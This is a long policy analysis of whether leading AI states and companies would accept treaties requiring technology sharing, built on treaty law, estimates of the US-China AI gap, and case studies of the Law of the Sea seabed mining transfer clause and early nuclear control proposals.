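# Whether leading AI states and companies would accept binding treaties that require them to share technology

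## What the question asks and how states bind themselves

Treaties on powerful technologies often limit what members may do and give other members access to what the most advanced members know. A country with no laboratory able to train a leading AI model gives up little by accepting a limit on training such models, and it may gain a good deal from the sharing. The state or company that is ahead in the technology, however, gives up room to advance and also gives those behind it part of what put it ahead.

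A leading state can stay out of a treaty. What a state can expect without an agreement is called its outside option, and a leader's is usually good because it keeps its lead, its profits and its freedom of action. The treaty may still be better for a leader that fears the technology itself or what a rival will do after catching up, since no state can limit a rival by passing laws at home. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, the United States and a handful of its companies lead, and China is the nearest follower. Whether the United States would accept binding limits together with a duty to share depends a good deal on what it would have to share and how long it expects to stay ahead.

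The models and training methods at issue belong to firms, not to the states that a treaty would bind. If the US government promised to transfer them, it would need legal authority to compel the firms, and it might owe them compensation because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution's Takings Clause.

### From a text to an obligation

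Negotiators first agree on a text, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules for treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. It takes on the full obligation by ratifying, a formal act that normally follows domestic approval, but is bound only once the treaty has entered into force. Each treaty sets its own condition for entry into force, often a number of ratifications and sometimes a list of states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so thirty years later it is still not in force.

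Negotiators can also spread the commitment over time. In a framework convention, states accept general duties first and specific ones later, in agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a hybrid version for AI, with a wide scope and specific obligations from the start on matters where states already converge. They warn that without these early obligations, the convention could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. Framework conventions would appeal to a leading AI state because it could join the convention and decline the protocol that requires sharing.

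Treaties are unusually hard to ratify in the United States. The president can negotiate and sign a treaty, but the Constitution allows ratification only if two thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 can block it when all 100 are present. In 1999, the nuclear test-ban treaty failed to win even a simple majority in the Senate. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification, but the Communist Party leadership controls that body, so the leadership effectively decides before China signs.

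Presidents often avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law just as a treaty does. Some executive agreements rest on ordinary legislation passed by a simple majority in both houses, the usual route for trade deals. Others rest on the president's own powers or on earlier statutes and treaties. A president can quickly join or leave an agreement that needs no new vote. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without going to the Senate, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A follower that accepts limits in return for American technology would have reason to ask which kind of agreement it is getting.

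A state that wants to join a treaty without fully accepting one of its clauses can attach a reservation, a statement made when signing or ratifying that excludes or modifies the clause's legal effect for that state. The Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation defeats the treaty's object and purpose. Follower states that see technology as what they gain from the treaty will therefore want the text to ban reservations.

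Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out the Vienna Convention's rules for leaving a treaty. A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, withdrawal is lawful only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that a likely example for an AI treaty is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

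He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. He bases this on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members who had to wait longer before resuming could fall behind.

A leader that withdraws from a treaty is free to build again, but it cannot take back what it has already taught others. Technology-sharing terms can therefore be harder to accept than limits that seem equally demanding.

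### What "sharing" can mean

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI, and that this claim is separate from any right to govern it. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, with Volvo, which patented the three-point seat belt and let every other carmaker use the patent free. The claim doesn't specify how people should receive the benefits. For AI, the paper mentions published research, released models, services free at the point of use and provision by states. A leading state or company would give up much more under some of these than under others.

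Treaty language covers a similar range, shown below from weak to strong with one AI example at each step. Model weights, in the second row, are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model.

| Term | What the follower gets | AI example | What the leader can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to products | Use of the finished good | Use of a model over the internet | All future use |
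| Paid licence | Permission to run or make the thing, on conditions | A copy of a model's weights for the licensee's own computers | The permission, though perhaps not the copy |
| Joint ownership | A share in the asset and a say in running it | A data centre of advanced chips that several states own | Little without the partners' consent |
| Transfer on mutually agreed terms | Know-how, if the owner consents to the deal | Training methods that a company's engineers teach a foreign partner under contract | Further help |
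| Mandatory transfer | Know-how, with or without the owner's consent | Training methods that a treaty body orders a company to disclose | Nothing |

The last two rows differ by only a few words. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" lets a company refuse to share its technology, so a clause that contains it may lead to no transfer at all. A mandatory transfer clause removes that option, and the United States rejected one for seabed mining in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

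Present practice does not fit the scale neatly. Selling chips belongs on the lowest step because chips are products, but a buyer can use them to train rival models, and the United States restricts their sale to China. It has also tightened the rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Although China trails the United States in AI, most of its leading developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, with no treaty requiring it. The most advanced American companies sell access to their models only as a service.

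### Who leads, and by how much

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds the index by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. It measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Over those three years, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Finke also assumes a lead of about seven months, but he cites Luke Emberson of Epoch, so his paper is not independent support.

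In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. This figure compares ways of releasing a model, wherever its developer is based, and covers only January to May 2026, so it does not mean that China gained three months. The test for catching up is also more generous. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If a strictly higher score is required, the lag rises to six months. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

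The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and found it about eight months behind. The method comes from educational testing. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to results on many tasks gives each model one ability score, and comparing scores over time gives the lag. The choice of tests affects the result as much as the calculation does.

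By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that developers cannot see in advance. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 per cent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, it scored 44 against 78. CAISI is an arm of one of the competitors, so some caution is warranted, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

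Some estimates measure the gap in performance rather than in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that top Chinese models trail by only 3 per cent. That figure compares scores on the LiveBench benchmark, 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, and a small difference near the top of a scale can take many months to close. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) also compares performance, though the same report puts American private investment in AI at 23 times China's.

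Public releases may also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate to account for this, though the two months are a personal estimate. Tom's Hardware also gives nine months, but as a forecast of how far China could fall behind under tighter controls. Most time-based estimates for 2026 are between six and nine months.

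Computing power alone would suggest a larger American lead. The United States has roughly 16 times as much of it for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that an advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation alone, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens that lead by about six and a half months, which would leave a gap close to the one Epoch observes. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, but if it is even roughly right, access to products, the weakest step on the scale, already passes on a good deal of know-how.

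### Three accounts of why leaders bind themselves

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber bases his argument in *Ruling the World* (2000) on what he calls go-it-alone power, which some states have because they can set up an arrangement and profit from it without the others. Once they do, the status quo is no longer available. The others must then join or be left out, and they may join even though they preferred the status quo. In his reading, Mexico was in this position when it joined the North American free trade area, after the United States and Canada had made their own deal.

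Gruber's account implies that the United States will write AI terms around its own chips and models, admit those who accept them, and stay out of any agreement in which countries behind it in AI set the terms of transfer. Much depends on whether the United States can get what it wants alone. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own AI development without an agreement and still keep a lead, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

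In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The leading state after a war knows that its advantage will fade. It can use the advantage while it lasts, or it can practise what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, accepting limits on its power and giving weaker states a voice in return for their agreement to rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. The weaker states agree because institutions protect them from both domination and abandonment by the leading state.

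Applied to AI, this predicts that the United States will offer limits and some sharing while its lead is intact, and will offer more if it expects the lead to shrink. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has instead proposed that democracies first make their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found no one with a clear answer.

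Scott Barrett, an economist, asks in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) when a treaty can enforce itself, given that no world government will do so. In the simplest version of the model, let S(k) be what a member gets when k states belong, and N(k) what an outsider gets. A membership of k is stable if

S(k) ≥ N(k − 1) and N(k) ≥ S(k + 1).

No member then gains by leaving, and no outsider gains by joining. Outsiders get much of the benefit of other states' restraint without restraining themselves, so stable treaties tend to be small or to achieve little. Treaty designers can change the payoffs. Non-party restrictions, which deny trade or technology to states that stay out, lower N. Payments and shared technology raise S for the states that receive them.

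On Barrett's account, the United States would join an AI treaty if it gained more from membership than from staying out, whatever the size of its lead. Verified limits on China would make membership more valuable, and a duty to share training methods would make it less so. Restrictions on non-members would hurt the United States only if its suppliers joined the treaty, above all Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

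## Deep seabed mining and the transfer clause the United States refused

Potato-sized lumps of ore called polymetallic nodules lie on the deep ocean floor, especially in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and most of them lie outside any country's jurisdiction. In the 1970s a few groups of companies, mostly American-led, were developing equipment to lift them from four or five kilometres down. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea would have let these companies mine only if they shared their equipment and know-how with an international competitor. The United States refused to sign. In 1994 other governments agreed to drop the condition, but the United States has still not ratified the convention.

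### The common heritage of mankind

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned a committee of the General Assembly that the technically advanced states would soon divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed a treaty to make the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, under an international agency that would license mining and spend the revenue mainly on poor countries. He expected revenue of about $6 billion a year by 1975, relying on estimates by the mining engineer John Mero that turned out to be far too optimistic.

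In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind, with no votes against and the United States in favour. States agreed less on what the phrase meant. American negotiators thought it meant that anyone could mine and would share some of the proceeds. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, thought it meant that mankind owned the nodules and that nobody could take any without permission from a body acting for mankind. Part XI of the convention, which governs the seabed, adopts the Group of 77's reading. It gives mankind as a whole all rights to the minerals and bars states and companies from claiming any except through the treaty.

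At the conference that began in 1973, the Group of 77 wanted an international agency to do all the mining, while industrial states wanted it only to issue licences. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, proposed a compromise in which private and state-owned companies would mine alongside an international company. The United States would help finance the international company and accept provisions for transferring technology to it. A later US government rejected the transfer principle Kissinger had proposed.

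The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) sets out the system this compromise produced, including the clauses that states later deleted. The Authority controls all mining in the area. Each party has one vote in its Assembly, and a 36-member Council is its executive. The Authority was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Any other miner needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority.

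An applicant for a contract must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data on both. The Authority then has 45 days to choose which part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states. Because the applicant does not know which part it will keep, it has no reason to make one better than the other. The Authority also gets a site that was surveyed at the applicant's expense.

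Under the 1982 text, member states were to cover the full cost of the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts, in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. The United States paid a quarter of that budget at the time. The Enterprise would have had a site, data and capital, but would still have lacked the know-how.

### What Annex III, Article 5 required

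Article 5 of the convention's Annex III was meant to supply the technology. When it applied, a company had to give the Authority a general description of its equipment and methods and say where others could obtain them. It did not have to reveal any secrets at this stage.

In its contract, the company had to promise to make the technology it used on the seabed available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions" whenever the Authority asked. The Authority could invoke this promise only if the Enterprise found that it could not buy the same or equally good technology on the open market on such terms. "Technology" covered specialised equipment and know-how, including manuals, designs, training and technical advice, along with the legal right to use them. That right was non-exclusive, so the company could still use the technology and license it to others.

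Companies often use technology that belongs to someone else, so the rules covered the owners too. If the technology was not generally on sale, a contractor had to get the owner's written assurance that the owner would also license it to the Enterprise. Without that assurance, the contractor could not use the technology on the seabed. A supplier with no interest in mining therefore had to accept the transfer terms or lose a customer.

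Another provision, known as the Brazil clause, extended these promises to developing countries that applied to mine a reserved site. Negotiators had narrowed the clause from an earlier draft. A developing country could use a contractor's technology only on the site that contractor had given up, could not pass it to a third country, and had no claim if the Enterprise had already requested or received technology from that contractor.

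If the two sides could not agree on a price, either could go to binding commercial arbitration. A company whose offer the arbitrators found unreasonable had 45 days to improve it, after which the Authority could fine it or suspend or end its contract. If the Enterprise still could not get what it needed, the Authority could call together the states with access to the technology, and those states had to take effective measures to make it available. The states' duty also covered technology for processing the minerals on land.

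The promises could be invoked until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The Enterprise has never produced anything, so under the original text that period would not yet have started.

On the scale of sharing terms, Article 5 belongs somewhere between the paid licence and the mandatory transfer, because the company would have been paid and would have accepted the duty by signing a contract. But the convention recognised no other way to mine, so a company that refused the duty would have had to give up mining. A company that accepted it would have trained a competitor that had interest-free capital and a site the company had surveyed. It is also unclear how arbitrators would have priced know-how that its owner would never have sold to a rival.

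American critics also worried about military uses of the technology, with some reason. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship that it passed off as a nodule miner, and a consortium led by Lockheed later leased the same ship for real mining tests.

Article 5 could bind companies only because they needed the Authority to grant them secure rights to a mining site. AI developers need no such rights from an international body. The nearest equivalent would be a treaty that controlled the supply of advanced chips and made access to them depend on sharing technology.

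### The mining companies and the 1980 law

The companies had begun looking for another source of mining rights well before the treaty text was final. In 1971 Congress received a seabed mining bill drafted by the American Mining Congress, the industry's trade association. In 1974 an American firm, Deepsea Ventures, told the State Department that it had discovered a deposit in the Pacific and claimed exclusive rights to it. The department refused to recognise the claim. By the end of the decade four international consortia had formed, whose members included US Steel, Kennecott and Lockheed as well as Canadian, Japanese and European firms. They told Congress that banks would not finance a mine without secure rights and that the draft treaty would make matters worse.

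Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980. It allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, to issue American companies licences to explore and permits to mine. The Act claims no sovereignty over the seabed and rests on the freedom of the high seas, the rule that ships of all states may use the open ocean. It provided for the United States and countries with similar laws to recognise each other's licences, and it barred commercial mining before 1988 to leave time for a treaty. Congress also created a tax on seabed minerals whose proceeds could go towards the revenue sharing that a treaty might require, so Washington did not object in 1980 to sharing money as such.

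The Act gave the United States a better alternative to the treaty just before the last rounds of negotiation. Companies could now expect some legal route to the nodules even if the treaty failed, although banks valued rights under American law alone less than rights that every country recognised.

### What the Reagan administration rejected

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and soon ordered a review of the draft treaty. On 29 January 1982, he announced that the United States would return to the talks and support ratification if the seabed part was changed to meet six conditions (Reagan Library 1982). It could not deter mining, it had to give present and future American companies access, and its voting rules had to reflect members' economic interests and contributions. It could not allow amendments to bind the United States without the Senate's consent, or set other undesirable precedents.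 Finally, the Senate had to be likely to approve the treaty, and on this point he said it should not contain the mandatory transfer of private technology or a share for national liberation movements.

The conference adopted the text on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained. France and Japan, which had their own seabed mining programmes, voted in favour.

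On 9 July Reagan announced that he would not sign. His statement, also in the Reagan Library (1982), lists five problems with the seabed provisions. Technology transfer is the fourth, and some of the others would have cost the mining companies at least as much.

The treaty limited how much nickel all seabed miners together could produce, in order to protect countries that mined it on land. Let T(t) be the trend value of world nickel consumption in year t, which the Authority would estimate from the previous 15 years of data, and let p be the first year of commercial mining. The ceiling for year t was

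C(t) = [T(p − 1) − T(p − 6)] + 0.6 × [T(t) − T(p − 1)].

The ceiling let seabed miners supply all the growth in consumption over the five years before mining began and 60 per cent of the growth after that. If trend consumption had started at 700,000 tonnes, roughly the world figure around 1980, and grown by 3 per cent a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would have been about 126,000 tonnes. Of this, 38,000 tonnes were reserved for the Enterprise, which left about 88,000. Each mine could produce up to 46,500 tonnes, so fewer than two other mines of that size could have opened at first, and about one more every three years after that. Four consortia and the French, Japanese, Soviet and Indian programmes were waiting to mine.

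Reagan also objected to how members could change the mining system. A conference was to review the system fifteen years after mining began. If the conference had not agreed after a further five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them. The United States could therefore have been bound by changes on which the Senate had never voted.

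The complaint about voting needs qualifying, because the 1982 text guaranteed a Council seat to the largest consumer of the minerals, probably the United States at the time. But the United States would have lost that guarantee if another country had consumed more, and its delegate would have had one vote in 36. The Soviet bloc was guaranteed at least three seats.

It is hard to say how much the transfer clause mattered on its own. The July statement lists it on the same line as the liberation movements, which suggests that it was not the main problem. In January, though, Reagan had singled it out as something the Senate would not accept. Some of his supporters cared most about the precedent. In a letter of 13 July 1982, in a White House file at the Reagan Library, Doug Bandow, a former deputy US representative to the conference, attacked the treaty's likely effect on other economic negotiations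 and listed the transfer of American technology among his complaints. Fear of precedent would also explain why the administration fought so hard over an industry that did not exist. Reagan conceded in July that markets did not yet justify mining. The clause alone might have been enough for the Senate to reject the treaty, but Reagan would not have signed even if it had been deleted, because the ceiling, the voting rules and the amendment procedure would have remained.

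The United States lost little by refusing. In his statement of 10 March 1983, reproduced by the Nippon Foundation as *President's Ocean Policy Statement* (1983), Reagan again gave the seabed provisions as his reason for not signing the convention. He did not object to its rules on navigation, and he announced that the United States would follow most of the rules outside the seabed provisions as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice.

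The administration then tried to build an alternative. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a way to settle overlapping claims to mine sites. In 1984 eight industrial states, this time including Japan, promised not to license mining on sites that another had already licensed. NOAA granted exploration licences to all four consortia that year.

No commercial mining followed, mainly because metal prices were too low. The industrial states had tried to use what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, but their separate arrangement yielded no profit, so other states did not have to join. France and Japan took part in that arrangement but had also signed the convention.

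### The 1994 revision

By November 1993, 60 states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had few members that could pay for it and hardly any that could mine.

The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on Part XI in 1990. Much of the final text comes from an unsigned draft that delegates called the "Boat Paper" after the picture on its cover. A collection of documents from the International Seabed Authority (2022) contains the draft's August and November 1993 versions, along with amendments from six early investors in seabed exploration: France, China, India, Japan, Russia and Interoceanmetal, a mainly East European group. Some of the countries negotiating the revision were therefore no longer only recipients of technology.

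The preamble of the resulting Agreement, as published in EUR-Lex, cites the turn towards "market-oriented approaches" and the wish for universal participation as reasons. The collapse of communism had weakened the case for an international state-funded mining company. The long delay in mining had also made the transfer clause worth less to the countries that gave it up.

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994. In the same resolution, the United Nations (1994) urged states to apply it provisionally from 16 November, the day the convention entered into force. The Agreement formally "implements" Part XI, but it prevails where the two conflict.

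| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must license it to the Enterprise on request | Article 5 deleted; the Enterprise and developing states buy on the open market or form joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start through joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling on nickel | No ceiling; trade rules against subsidies apply |
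| Payments by miners | $1 million a year, then up to 12 per cent of the metals' value or up to 70 per cent of part of net proceeds | Rates within the range that miners on land pay |
| American seat on the Council | Only while it is the largest consumer | Reserved for the state with the largest economy in November 1994 |
| Council votes on substance | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus, depending on the matter | Two thirds, unless most members of one group of states object; consensus for some matters |
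| Amendments | Three quarters of parties can change the system after a review | Council and Assembly must both approve |

Some of the sharing rules remain. Members must cooperate to promote technology transfer. If the Enterprise or a developing country cannot buy the technology it needs, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help, on commercial terms and with protection for intellectual property. The two-site rule also remains, so a contractor must hand over its survey data on a site it will not mine. The contractor now has first refusal on a joint venture there, and it may apply for the site if the Enterprise has not done so within 15 years.

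American supporters of the convention claim that the Agreement met all of Reagan's objections. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* makes this claim and adds that the United States could block most substantive Council decisions. That is roughly right but overstated. The United States could block mining regulations, revenue sharing and amendments to Part XI alone, because these require consensus in the Council. To block many other decisions, it would need the support of two of the three other states in its group of large consumers. An amendment can still bind a party that has not ratified it once three quarters of the parties have, though the United States could have blocked it in the Council. The revenue-sharing clause also still mentions peoples that have not attained independence, the language behind Reagan's objection about liberation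 movements.

### Who joined, and what happened in the Senate

Germany acceded in October 1994, Japan ratified in June 1996 and Britain acceded in July 1997. France, Italy, Russia and China also joined between 1995 and 1997. The Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996, according to i-law's *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The convention now has 172 parties, according to lagen.nu's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982).

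The United States signed the 1994 Agreement the day after its adoption, though it has never signed the convention. Bill Clinton sent both to the Senate in October 1994. A month later the Republicans won control of the chamber, and Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and never brought it to a vote. Under later chairmen the committee approved it by 19 votes to none in February 2004 and by 17 to 4 in October 2007, but the full Senate did not vote either time. When John Kerry held new hearings in 2012, 34 Republican senators, exactly enough to block ratification, had declared their opposition by mid-July.

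George W. Bush and Barack Obama both asked for ratification of the convention, as did the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry. Naval officers preferred treaty-based navigation rights to customary ones, which can shift as other states change their practice. Oil companies wanted international recognition for American claims to the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. Lockheed Martin, which held two of the exploration licences from 1984, wrote to the committee in 2012 that it could not invest in mining without rights that other countries recognised. The following year its British subsidiary obtained an exploration contract from the Authority, with Britain as sponsor.

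Opponents answered that the United States already enjoyed the navigation rights and had a navy to defend them. They objected to the convention's compulsory settlement of disputes, which they expected other states to use against American environmental policy. They also objected to a clause outside Part XI that requires states to pay up to 7 per cent of the value of oil and gas from the outer continental shelf, money that the Authority distributes. Donald Rumsfeld, who had lobbied allied governments against the treaty as Reagan's envoy, testified against it in 2012.

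A deeper objection concerned ownership. *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation during the negotiations, contrasts the common heritage principle with the American belief that property belongs to those who take the risk of finding resources and work to extract them. No change to the transfer clause could resolve this objection, and the 1994 Agreement kept the common heritage principle.

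Supporters and opponents of the Law of the Sea Treaty both claimed Reagan was on their side. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* relies on a 1982 diary entry in which he decided not to sign even without the seabed mining provisions. The entry is good evidence of his private view. The paper also cites his January conditions to show that his objections went beyond mining. This argument is less convincing, because Reagan introduced those conditions as changes to the seabed part. In public, he promised to support ratification if he obtained them.

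### Did deleting the clause work?

Germany and Britain are the best evidence that it did. Both refused to sign in 1982 and joined within three years of the revision. But the revision made all the changes in the table at once, so we cannot tell from their accession how much the transfer clause mattered. Japan is weaker evidence because, like France, it voted for the 1982 text and signed it with Article 5 in place. An advanced country could evidently accept the clause, at least enough to sign, when it expected to benefit from the rest of the system or hoped to revise it later.

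The revision changed the US executive's position. Every president from Clinton to Obama supported the convention that Reagan had refused, and they probably would not have done so with Article 5 still in force. Supporters thought the deletion was important. UNCLOS Debate's *Treaty modifications in 1994 addressed national security concerns over technology transfer provisions* concedes that the original clause harmed American security and economic interests, and argues that the remaining duty to promote transfer does not force any company to give up technology.

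So deleting the transfer clause was probably necessary for American support but not sufficient for ratification. By 2012 most of the opposition concerned sovereignty, courts and royalties, which the 1994 negotiators had barely addressed. Because ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, a treaty can have the support of the president, the armed forces and the affected companies and still fail if more than a third of senators object to it in principle.

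The developing countries also gave up the transfer clause without securing US ratification in return. The Agreement needed 40 states to enter into force, including several with large investments in seabed mining, but the United States did not have to be one of them. Once it took effect, developing countries had lost the clause whether or not the Senate acted. Follower states in an AI negotiation could protect themselves by making any softer sharing terms depend on the leader's ratification, but a hostile Senate could then keep the whole treaty from taking effect.

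### Mining outside the treaty

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has explored the Pacific seabed for over a decade through subsidiaries that are sponsored by Nauru and Tonga and hold contracts with the Authority. It could not start mining because the Authority had no regulations for commercial extraction. In 2021 Nauru used a provision of the 1994 Agreement that gives the Council two years to finish such regulations once a state asks for them. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023. Under the same provision, it must then consider an application to mine even without finished regulations and can approve it provisionally, but members disagreed over how this would work.

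On 24 April 2025 Donald Trump ordered his officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 Act, including for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The order still asked them to report on whether an international benefit-sharing scheme was feasible. Within a week an American subsidiary of The Metals Company had applied for a mining permit and two exploration licences. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, protested, as did the Chinese government, which held more exploration contracts with the Authority than any other country and so had more to lose from a rival system.

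The American process has moved quickly. The company replaced its first application, to mine about 25,000 square kilometres, with a combined application to explore and mine about 65,000. Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) reports that NOAA found in March that this application substantially met the Act's requirements. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that NOAA found it fully compliant on 28 April. Despite that headline, NOAA had not yet approved a licence. In May it certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, which allowed work on an environmental assessment to begin.

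Other companies are following the same route. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. received a similar finding of substantial compliance in June. The Authority had still not completed its mining regulations at the end of May, according to the Investing News Network. The Metals Company nevertheless continues to share some information with the Authority, and in April it contributed ten years of biological and geochemical data from the Pacific to the Authority's open database.

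The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of an exploration application. They argue that the agency broke the 1980 Act by withholding the relevant studies from the public, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The complaint is about procedure under American law, and the plaintiffs do not ask the court to apply the convention.

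The company had expected the permit process to end by March 2027, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. On 9 November 2026, the company said it now expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company's shares rose 13 per cent that morning.

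An American permit would secure the company's mining rights only under American law. The convention forbids its parties to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the treaty, and the company depends on firms from countries that are parties. Its offshore partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, a Japanese smelter has processed its nodules, and Korea Zinc, a South Korean refiner, has bought a stake in it. If those governments enforce the rule, the United States may have difficulty getting the metal raised and refined, even though it can license the mining alone. Otherwise, it will have lost very little by staying outside the treaty.

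## Nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered under the Baruch Plan to give them up and put its nuclear plants and know-how under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms. By 1968 the two countries were jointly sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their bombs, barred most other countries from having any and promised civilian nuclear technology in return. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 15.

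### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, headed a committee to prepare the American position. The committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Their study became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

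In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that letting states run their own nuclear industries under inspection would fail. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve much the same work until a late stage, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, each as well informed as the people running it. The group doubted that good scientists would take the job or that any country, including the United States, would tolerate the intrusion.

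The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and the plants that made fissionable material, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. States and companies could operate research reactors, and later power stations, under licence and with leased fuel. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, whatever its owner claimed. The plants would be spread among countries so that no government could get them all by seizing those on its territory.

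The licensing scheme rested partly on the consultants' mistaken hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope that would make it very hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that other scientists criticised the idea at the time and that it never worked well enough.

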